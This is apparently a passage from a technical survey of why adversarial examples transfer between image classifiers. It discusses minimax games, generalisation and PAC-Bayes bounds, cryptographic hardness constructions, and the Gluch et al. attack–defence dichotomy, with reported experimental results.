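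For linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss, Bose and colleagues solve the game exactly in the ℓ∞ norm. Let w* be the weights that minimise the average of log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If no weight in w* is zero, the best attack moves x to x − yε sign(w*). All inputs with the same label get the same shift, which moves the two class means towards the decision boundary. For classifiers with polynomial features, inputs with the same label can get different shifts. On a dataset of two interlocking crescents, the attack pushed the tips of the crescents closer together.

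Bose and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks of each of five architectures and attacked them with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives error rates averaged over the five target architectures, including that of the source network. The input-diversity attack randomly resizes and pads the image while computing the perturbation.

| Source architecture | No attack | Momentum attack | Input-diversity attack | Trained generator |
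|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.4% | 68.4% | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10.4% | 60.8% | 68.2% | 92.4% |
| VGG-16 | 10.4% | 49.4% | 62.7% | 92.5% |

The generator was the most successful attack with every source, and its results varied little between sources. Its advantage may be exaggerated, because the older attacks used the settings from their original papers. With VGG-16 as the source, the momentum attack was no more successful on other VGG-16 networks (49.9%) than on ResNet-18 (50.0%). Perturbations usually transfer better within an architecture, so the settings may not have suited these networks.

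The generator's advantage was much smaller when the attacker knew the target's architecture but not its training data. It fooled the CIFAR-10 targets on 87.0% of inputs, compared with 84.0% for the input-diversity attack, and the two tied at 89.5% on MNIST. Bose and colleagues called larger datasets such as ImageNet a major challenge for the method.

### Transfer as a generalisation problem

Many attackers compute perturbations on a few source networks and hope they work on others. This resembles ordinary machine learning, where a classifier learns from a sample and has to work on new data. Perturbations can generalize to new inputs or to new classifiers, and a good result for one doesn't imply a good result for the other.

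In *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wang and Farnia (2023) study how well attacks generalise to new inputs. They score an attack by the lowest average loss that any network in the target family can reach on the perturbed data, which is the attacker's objective in Bose and colleagues' game with λ = 0. The attack's generalisation error is its score on n training inputs minus its score on the true distribution.

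To make the attack unique, they replace the fixed budget with a penalty of λ/2 times the average squared length of the perturbations. Here λ must be large enough compared with the curvature of the source's loss. Their upper bound on the generalisation error grows with

(B + L/λ)(R_V + LR/τ²) · log n · log D / n,

plus a term of order 1/√n. B is a bound on the size of the whole data matrix, so it usually grows with n. D is the largest layer width, and τ measures how comfortably λ meets the smoothness condition. L limits how quickly the source's output can change with its input, while R and R_V measure the complexity of the source and of the target family. An attack computed on a source with small weights should therefore lose little of its effect on new inputs.

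The bound does not show that the attack transfers to another network, because the theorem only compares the attack's scores on training and test inputs. Adding no perturbation at all also gives similar scores on both, even though it does not fool any classifier.

Wang and Farnia measured transfer from adversarially trained AlexNet and Inception sources to ordinary VGG-16 and ResNet-18 targets. They trained the sources on half of the training images and the targets on the other half, and counted only inputs that the target had labelled correctly. To improve generalisation, they either limited how much each layer of the source can stretch its input (spectral regularisation) or stopped training when validation accuracy was highest. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for PGD attacks in the ℓ2 norm, with AlexNet sources and VGG-16 as the target. The accuracy gap is the source's training accuracy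 minus its test accuracy.

| Change to the source's training | Accuracy gap, before and after | Transfer rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral regularisation | 54.5 → 34.2 points | 10.5% → 16.2% |
| Early stopping | 57.9 → 6.1 points | 9.8% → 15.4% |

Both changes increased transfer by almost the same amount, although early stopping reduced the accuracy gap more than twice as much, so the gap can't fully explain the improvement. Both methods also tend to produce simpler networks, and Demontis and colleagues had already found that simpler sources often give better transfer. Wang and Farnia's results were similar for other sources, targets and datasets, with the largest improvements on SVHN. One pair of SVHN results probably contains a copying error, because all six averages for the one-step attack are the same for AlexNet and Inception.

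### New classifiers drawn from another distribution

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, apply the analogy to new classifiers. They treat the sources as a random sample from one distribution of networks, and the target as a draw from another. For a fixed perturbed input, let the attacker's loss be low when a network is fooled. Then

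average loss on targets = average loss on the sampled sources + sampling error + shift.

The sampling error is the difference between the sampled sources and the distribution they were drawn from, and the shift is the difference between that distribution and the target distribution.

The standard tool for sampling error is the PAC-Bayes theorem. With probability 1 − δ, for a loss between 0 and 1, it limits the error to

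√[(KL + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n−1))].

Here n is the number of source networks, and KL measures how much the attacker's probability distribution over perturbations differs from one fixed before seeing those networks. With KL = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.84 for 5 sources, 0.28 for 50 and 0.10 for 500. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing for an attack computed on only a few networks, even without any shift.

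Zheng and colleagues' own bound on this part includes the sharpness of the loss around the perturbed input. If the loss stays low nearby, the attack is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of the sampled sources. Demontis and colleagues make a similar point about the variability of the source's loss.

PAC-Bayes assumes that new networks come from the same distribution as the sources, so it does not cover the shift. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-50 source and a vision transformer target, which differ in architecture and training even when they share data. A simple way to bound the effect of the shift is to use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If this distance is 0.3, an attack that fools 90% of the source distribution must fool at least 60% of the target distribution. But if no network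 can belong to both distributions, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless, even when one perturbation fools every network in both.

Zheng and colleagues define a narrower measure, the adversarial model discrepancy, which counts only the differences that matter for the attack. This discrepancy can give a tighter bound, but an attacker without access to the target distribution can't measure it directly. So the theorem shows what good transfer requires, but the attacker can't use it to predict a success rate. Zheng and colleagues use the theorem to justify choosing sources with different weaknesses and looking for perturbations in flat regions of the loss.

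### Which gains hold up

Zheng and colleagues divide existing transfer attacks into four kinds. The first changes the optimisation, for example by adding momentum, to avoid poor local optima. The second transforms the image during the attack to imitate a wider range of networks. The third disrupts the features in a network's intermediate layers, and the fourth modifies the source classifier or combines several. The researchers argue that most of these methods address only one or two of the factors in their bound, and report that their own method, which combines flatness with diverse sources, clearly outperformed 23 others on ImageNet-type images and CIFAR-10.

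Improvements on ordinary targets often shrink on robust ones, as the improvement from momentum did in the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. Bose and colleagues' generator caused an average error of over 90% on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but it raised the error of a network adversarially trained with PGD only from 12.9% to 21.6%. The best older method raised that network's error to 17.2%. They used ordinary sources, which the later comparisons of ordinary and robust networks suggest are a poor choice against robust targets.

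The ranking of methods can also change with the target. In Bose and colleagues' experiments, an attack designed to tolerate small shifts of the image was the weakest on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, with an average error rate of about 21%. But it was the best of the older methods on three of the four networks trained partly on perturbations made on other networks, with error rates between 28.8% and 33.1%. The generator reached 41.4% to 52.2% on the same three networks. Each of these figures comes from a single trained target, so they don't show how much results vary between networks with the same defence.

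## Transfer when attacker and defender have limited computing power

The minimax theorem places no limit on either side's computing power. In practice, such limits can help the defender, because adversarial examples may exist that no attacker can find. They can also help the attacker, because one attack may fool every classifier that the defender could realistically train, even when V is 0. This second effect matters more for transfer, because V is probably close to 0 for common image datasets.

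### Adversarial examples that nobody can find

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses digital signatures to protect a classifier. The holder of a private key signs messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Cryptographers assume that nobody without the private key can sign a new message in a feasible time.

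The construction starts with any classifier h that is accurate but vulnerable. Inputs are strings of bits, and the budget limits how many bits the attacker may change. The construction adds to each input x a short signature and the public key that checks it. The new classifier outputs h(x) if the signature is valid. Otherwise it rejects the input, and the attack fails.

An attacker who changes x must therefore forge a signature for the new version. An attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature, and replacing a signature uses little of the budget because signatures are short. An attacker might also replace the public key with one whose private key they hold. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues store the public key in an error-correcting code, a redundant encoding that still gives the right key after an attacker changes a fixed fraction of its bits. They prove that polynomial-time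 attackers can raise the error only negligibly above h's ordinary error. An attacker with unlimited computing power and a slightly larger budget does at least as much damage as before.

Garg and colleagues give a second construction for systems that can't reject an input, such as one that has to react to a traffic sign. Each input contains a message, a public key and n identical copies of a short string. The label is 1 if the string is a valid signature of the message and 0 if it isn't. The classifier predicts 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling every copy, which takes more changes than the budget allows, and can turn a 0 into a 1 only by forging a signature. Fast attackers therefore cause almost no errors, but an attacker with unlimited computing power can fool the classifier on every input with label 0, which is half of them.

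The unlimited attacker succeeds only because this classifier accepts a single valid copy. A classifier that followed the majority of the copies would resist every attacker with the same budget, so V is 0 for this task. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a separation for one classifier doesn't rule out a better classifier for the same task. They prove a stronger result by applying the first construction to a task for which no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a robust classifier.

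The NP-hardness of attacking a single network concerns only the worst case, so it is not enough for a defence of this kind. Garg and colleagues prove that if unlimited attackers do noticeably better than fast ones, and the data are easy to generate, then a fast algorithm can generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution but that no fast algorithm can solve. They leave open whether image classifiers could have such protection. There is little sign of it so far, since PGD fools ordinary networks on nearly every image.

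### Robust classifiers that nobody can learn

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The paper argues against the second reason. If a robust classifier exists and the true task is one of 2^d possibilities, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to find it, although the search may take exponential time.

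They also show that the third reason is possible. They construct a task that has a robust classifier and that a linear classifier can learn easily. But any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs exponentially many averages to find a robust classifier, even for small perturbations. Such algorithms include logistic regression and the gradient methods that train neural networks, but not nearest-neighbour classifiers. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removes this restriction on the algorithm by relying on a standard cryptographic assumption.

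The clearest construction for transfer is in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019). It uses a pseudorandom function F, which turns a string x into a single bit with the help of a secret key. Without the key, no fast algorithm can predict the bit for a new x, even after seeing many examples. The two classes are

label 0: (0, Encode(x, F(x))) and label 1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − F(x))),

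where Encode is an error-correcting code. The first bit gives the label away, so learning an accurate classifier is trivial. The attacker simply sets the first bit to 0 in every input. A classifier then has to predict F(x), so every classifier that a fast algorithm has learned from examples errs about half the time. A classifier with the key can decode the rest of the input and compare it with F(x). It makes no errors even if the attacker changes an eighth of all the bits.

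V is therefore 0 for a given key, yet a one-bit attack works on every classifier that a fast algorithm can learn. The attacker needs no source classifier and hardly any computation. The first bit is a fragile feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, and classifiers share it because the only robust alternative is too hard to learn. This may be one reason networks share weaknesses that a better classifier would avoid.

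The robust classifier in this example is fast for anyone who knows the key. Degwekar and colleagues also replace F with a function that no fast algorithm can compute, with or without a key. No fast classifier is then robust, so the fast classifiers form a restricted family with a high unavoidable error, as in Meunier and colleagues' version of the minimax theorem.

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a robust classifier exists and runs quickly, but one fast attack defeats every classifier that a fast algorithm can learn. The robust classifier can then tell the attacked inputs of the two classes apart, but no fast algorithm can learn to do so. This is enough to build a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert and is the basis of much of cryptography. They would be very surprised if classifying photographs yielded such a function. They suggest that for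 natural tasks with a robust classifier, a fast algorithm for learning one probably exists but hasn't been found yet.

### Attacks with no perturbation budget

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025; since revised) limits the computing power of both the attacker and the defender. It measures this power by circuit size, the number of logic gates in a circuit, which roughly corresponds to running time. Both sides know what kind of task they face, but have to learn the particular data distribution and labelling rule from examples.

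A transferable attack is a circuit that produces an input x without seeing any classifier. The defender receives x and answers with a label and a flag, which marks the input as suspicious. The attack must meet two conditions against every defender below a given size:

- The defender's label is wrong with at least a stated probability.
- The defender flags x about as often as it flags a natural input.

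In an adversarial defence, the defender first publishes an accurate classifier f and a rule for flagging inputs. The rule may use random numbers that the defender keeps private. The attacker studies the classifier and the rule, then sends an input x. Against every attacker below a given size, either f usually classifies the attacker's inputs correctly or the rule flags them at a different rate from natural inputs.

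Neither definition includes a perturbation budget, so the attacker may send any input, whether or not it resembles a particular natural one. The second condition replaces the budget by requiring the input to look natural to every defender below the size limit. Because V is defined for a budget, it is not directly relevant to whether a transferable attack exists. The definitions also assume that every possible input has a true label, including inputs that never occur naturally.

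### The dichotomy for classification

Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable task with two labels has a transferable attack or an adversarial defence, if the winning side may use roughly the square of the other side's computing power. Let S be the winner's approximate circuit size. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − e, a circuit of size √S/(4 log S) can learn the task with an error below e, where e is less than 1/25. The table gives the guarantees for e = 0.01. The winning circuit may exist for only about half of all input lengths.

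| | Transferable attack | Adversarial defence |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the winner | Proportional to S | Proportional to S plus the cost of running f |
| Opponents | All defenders up to size √S/log S | All attackers up to three quarters of that size |
| Errors on the attacker's inputs | At least 10% | Below 25%, unless the flags differ |
| Difference in flag rates between attacker's and natural inputs | Less than 1 percentage point | At least 0.005 percentage points, unless errors are below 25% |

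The guarantee for the defence is weak. If the rule flags about half of all natural inputs, reliably detecting a difference of 0.005 percentage points would require observing hundreds of millions of inputs.

The proof uses a zero-sum game in which each side chooses a circuit of limited size. For the table's values, the defender's score is essentially

(probability of a correct label)/0.9 + (difference in flag rates)/0.01.

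1. There are finitely many circuits of a given size, so the game has a value if both sides may choose at random. The optimal random choice might involve a huge number of circuits, however, and the winner has to fit inside one circuit of limited size.
2. A small sample from the optimal mixture does almost as well, much as a small opinion poll can represent a whole country. The sample must work against every opposing circuit at once, and there are about 2^(m log m) circuits of size m. The required sample grows with the logarithm of this number, so about m log m circuits are enough. Together they have a size of about m², apart from logarithmic factors, and this is where the quadratic gap comes from.
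3. If the value is below 1, the attacker wins. The sampled attackers, each used with equal probability, keep every defender's score below 1. Both parts of the score must then be below 1, so each defender is right less than 90% of the time and its flag rates differ by less than one percentage point. This mixture is a transferable attack.
4. If the value is at least 1, the defender wins and has a good mixture of defenders, B. The defence publishes an ordinary learned classifier f and privately tosses a coin. Depending on the result, it flags an input either when B flags it or when B and f disagree about the label.

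To see why step 4 works, suppose B's own flags don't detect an attack, but B is wrong on only 5% of the attacker's inputs and 5% of natural inputs. If f is wrong on 40% of the attacker's inputs and 1% of natural inputs, then B and f disagree on at least 35% of the attacker's inputs but at most 6% of natural inputs, so the second check detects the attack. The attacker can avoid this only by sending inputs that f mostly labels correctly, in which case f is robust.

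Gluch and colleagues describe the mixture of attackers as the theoretical counterpart of attacks computed on several networks at once. Perdomo and Singer's attack also mixes perturbations, but they give a procedure for finding them, while Gluch and colleagues prove only that suitable circuits exist. Writing out the game would require listing every circuit of the given size, which is infeasible for all but the smallest sizes.

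### An attack based on public-key encryption

Either outcome is possible. For the attack, Gluch and colleagues use public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the secret key decrypt it. Each natural input has the form

(public key, y, encryption of y),

and its label is the bit y. A classifier can simply read the second entry, so the task is easy to learn. For all inputs with this public key, the true label is the bit inside the encryption, even if the second entry is different.

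The attacker copies the public key from an example, chooses two random bits y and y′ independently, and sends (public key, y′, encryption of y). The second entry carries no information about the label, so any polynomial-time defender is wrong about half the time. The defender can't flag the input, because noticing that y′ differs from y would require breaking the encryption. The attack takes little computation and works against all such defenders, so the attacker needs no more computing power than the defender.

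This is the same as replacing the second entry of a natural input with a random bit. The definition allows arbitrary inputs, but this attack would work even if the attacker could change only one bit. Like the attack on Degwekar and colleagues' task, it exploits a copy of the label that is easy to alter.

Gluch and colleagues can also extend any task so that it has a transferable attack. They attach a public key and an encrypted bit to each input. The bit is always 0 in natural inputs, but if it is 1, the true label is reversed. The attacker encrypts a random bit and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. If the original task were to distinguish cats from dogs, the attack would leave the image unchanged, so the extension doesn't reveal any weakness in the original task.

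Some tasks have a defence instead. Suppose inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 999, all equally likely, and the label is 1 for numbers at or above an unknown threshold and 0 for those below it. If the defender's largest example with label 0 is 480 and the smallest with label 1 is 510, the defender knows every label except those from 481 to 509. The defender flags these 29 numbers, which are only 2.9% of natural inputs. An attacker can cause an error only by sending one of them, so the defender flags every such attack, however much computing power the attacker has.

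### The earlier result with watermarks

The dichotomy simplifies an earlier result by the same first author. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) shows that every learning task has a transferable attack, an adversarial defence or a watermark. Here, a watermark lets the owner of a classifier recognise a stolen copy. The owner trains the classifier together with secret test inputs that look natural. Someone who relies on the stolen classifier gets too many of these inputs wrong, but someone who has used enough computing power to train another classifier can classify them correctly.

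The newer proof shows that two possibilities are enough when the gap is quadratic. Part of the simplification may come from a weaker definition of defence. The 2024 version requires the defender to accept natural inputs and either reject the attacker's inputs or make few errors on them, while the newer version requires only a slight difference between average flag rates. The newer attack also needs only public-key encryption, whereas the 2024 attack needed fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data and is probably a stronger assumption.

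Under the 2024 paper's rule of thumb, a defender with a computing budget of about T² can build a defence against an attacker with a budget of T, whenever one exists under the paper's assumptions. If the defender fails with that budget, the failure is evidence for a transferable attack, but this evidence would be weak in practice because the defender may have used the wrong algorithm.

Głuch and colleagues also argue that computing power determines whether adversarial examples transfer between any two accurate but vulnerable models. Tramèr and colleagues had used altered MNIST images to refute the hypothesis that they always do. But Głuch and colleagues point out that a transferable attack, as they define it, has no source model. Its existence therefore does not imply that a perturbation computed on one network works on another.

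### Tasks with many valid answers

The proof of the dichotomy fails at step 4 for generative tasks, such as writing text. An input to such a task can have many valid answers, so a disagreement between B and f no longer means that one of them is wrong.

Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the advantage in computing power is below quadratic. The task is based on a long calculation whose steps must be done in order, so extra processors hardly speed it up. An input at level ℓ contains the state of the calculation after ℓ steps and a short proof that it is correct. A valid answer is a state at least √ℓ steps further on, again with a proof. Half of the inputs are encrypted, which hides their level, but the defender can still compute on them.

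Suppose a defender spends a million steps on training and then publishes a fixed model. The model could store the state after a million steps and give it as the answer to every much easier question. But the attacker can encrypt that answer and send it back as a new question, and the model has no later state stored to answer with. More generally, the attacker can keep feeding the model its own answers. Each valid answer moves the calculation forward, so after at most about 2,000 rounds the questions reach level one million and the model soon fails. Because the questions are encrypted, the defender can't notice that the level is unusually high. So no fixed model is an adversarial defence if running it takes far fewer than 1,000 steps.

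A defender who computes after the question arrives can start from the state in the question and compute the next √ℓ steps. For a question at level one million, that is only 1,000 steps. An attacker with about as much computing power as the training phase cannot reach a much higher level, so this defender can answer every question the attacker can produce. No transferable attack exists, because it would have to fool this defender too.

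Gluch and colleagues call this an active defence. In a second task, the scarce resource is data instead of time. A fixed model trained on K examples can be fooled, but a defender can answer correctly by collecting about √K new examples after receiving the question. An active defence has no such advantage in classification, because its answers can serve as B in step 4. The defender can publish a fixed classifier and flag inputs on which the active defence disagrees with it.

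It remains open whether the dichotomy holds for generative tasks at a quadratic gap, and whether it can fail for classification when the gap is smaller than quadratic. The constructed tasks rely on several advanced cryptographic assumptions. Gluch and colleagues relate active defences to a 2025 finding by Zaremba and colleagues that reasoning models often become more robust when they compute for longer before answering. However, they note that their own active defender carries out a separate calculation instead of building on the published model. For image classifiers, Gluch and colleagues cite an evaluation by Croce and colleagues, in which none of the tested defences that adapt after seeing the input improved on fixed ones.

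### Image classifiers

The dichotomy is hard to apply to image classifiers, partly because its notion of defence differs from robust accuracy. A classifier could misclassify most images perturbed by 8/255 and still be part of an adversarial defence if some program flagged these images at a slightly different rate than unperturbed ones. Conversely, a perturbation that fools many networks does not count as a transferable attack if a fast program can detect it.

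The quadratic gap is also very large in practice. If defenders use 10¹⁸ operations, the attacker may need about 10³⁶ for the theorem to apply. The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow longer, and its constants are unspecified, so it can't be used to predict results for images of a fixed size. Even where it applies, it doesn't determine which side wins.

In the cryptographic tasks, once the attacker has altered the plain copy of the label, no fast algorithm can recover the label from the rest of the input. Photographs differ because people still recognise them after a change of 8/255. If a program of feasible size can do what people do, no attack limited to such changes can fool every defender of that size.

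On these tasks, every classifier that a fast algorithm can learn does no better than chance under Degwekar and colleagues' attack. Experiments don't show this kind of failure. The best CIFAR-10 networks stay far above chance under attack, and PGD perturbations of up to 4/255 rarely transferred between Wang and colleagues' robust networks.

A less extreme computational barrier could still exist. For example, fast algorithms might be unable to learn a classifier with much more than 80% robust accuracy. Degwekar and colleagues' converse would connect such a limit to cryptography only if a single attack imposed it on every classifier that a fast algorithm can learn. AutoAttack and similar attacks adapt to each network, so their results can't show that such a single attack exists.

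Richardson and Weiss's results on synthetic faces provide some evidence against a computational barrier, since an ordinary training algorithm for support vector machines found a fairly robust classifier where convolutional networks failed. At least for images of that kind, this fits the fourth of Bubeck and colleagues' explanations, that people have been using the wrong algorithm.
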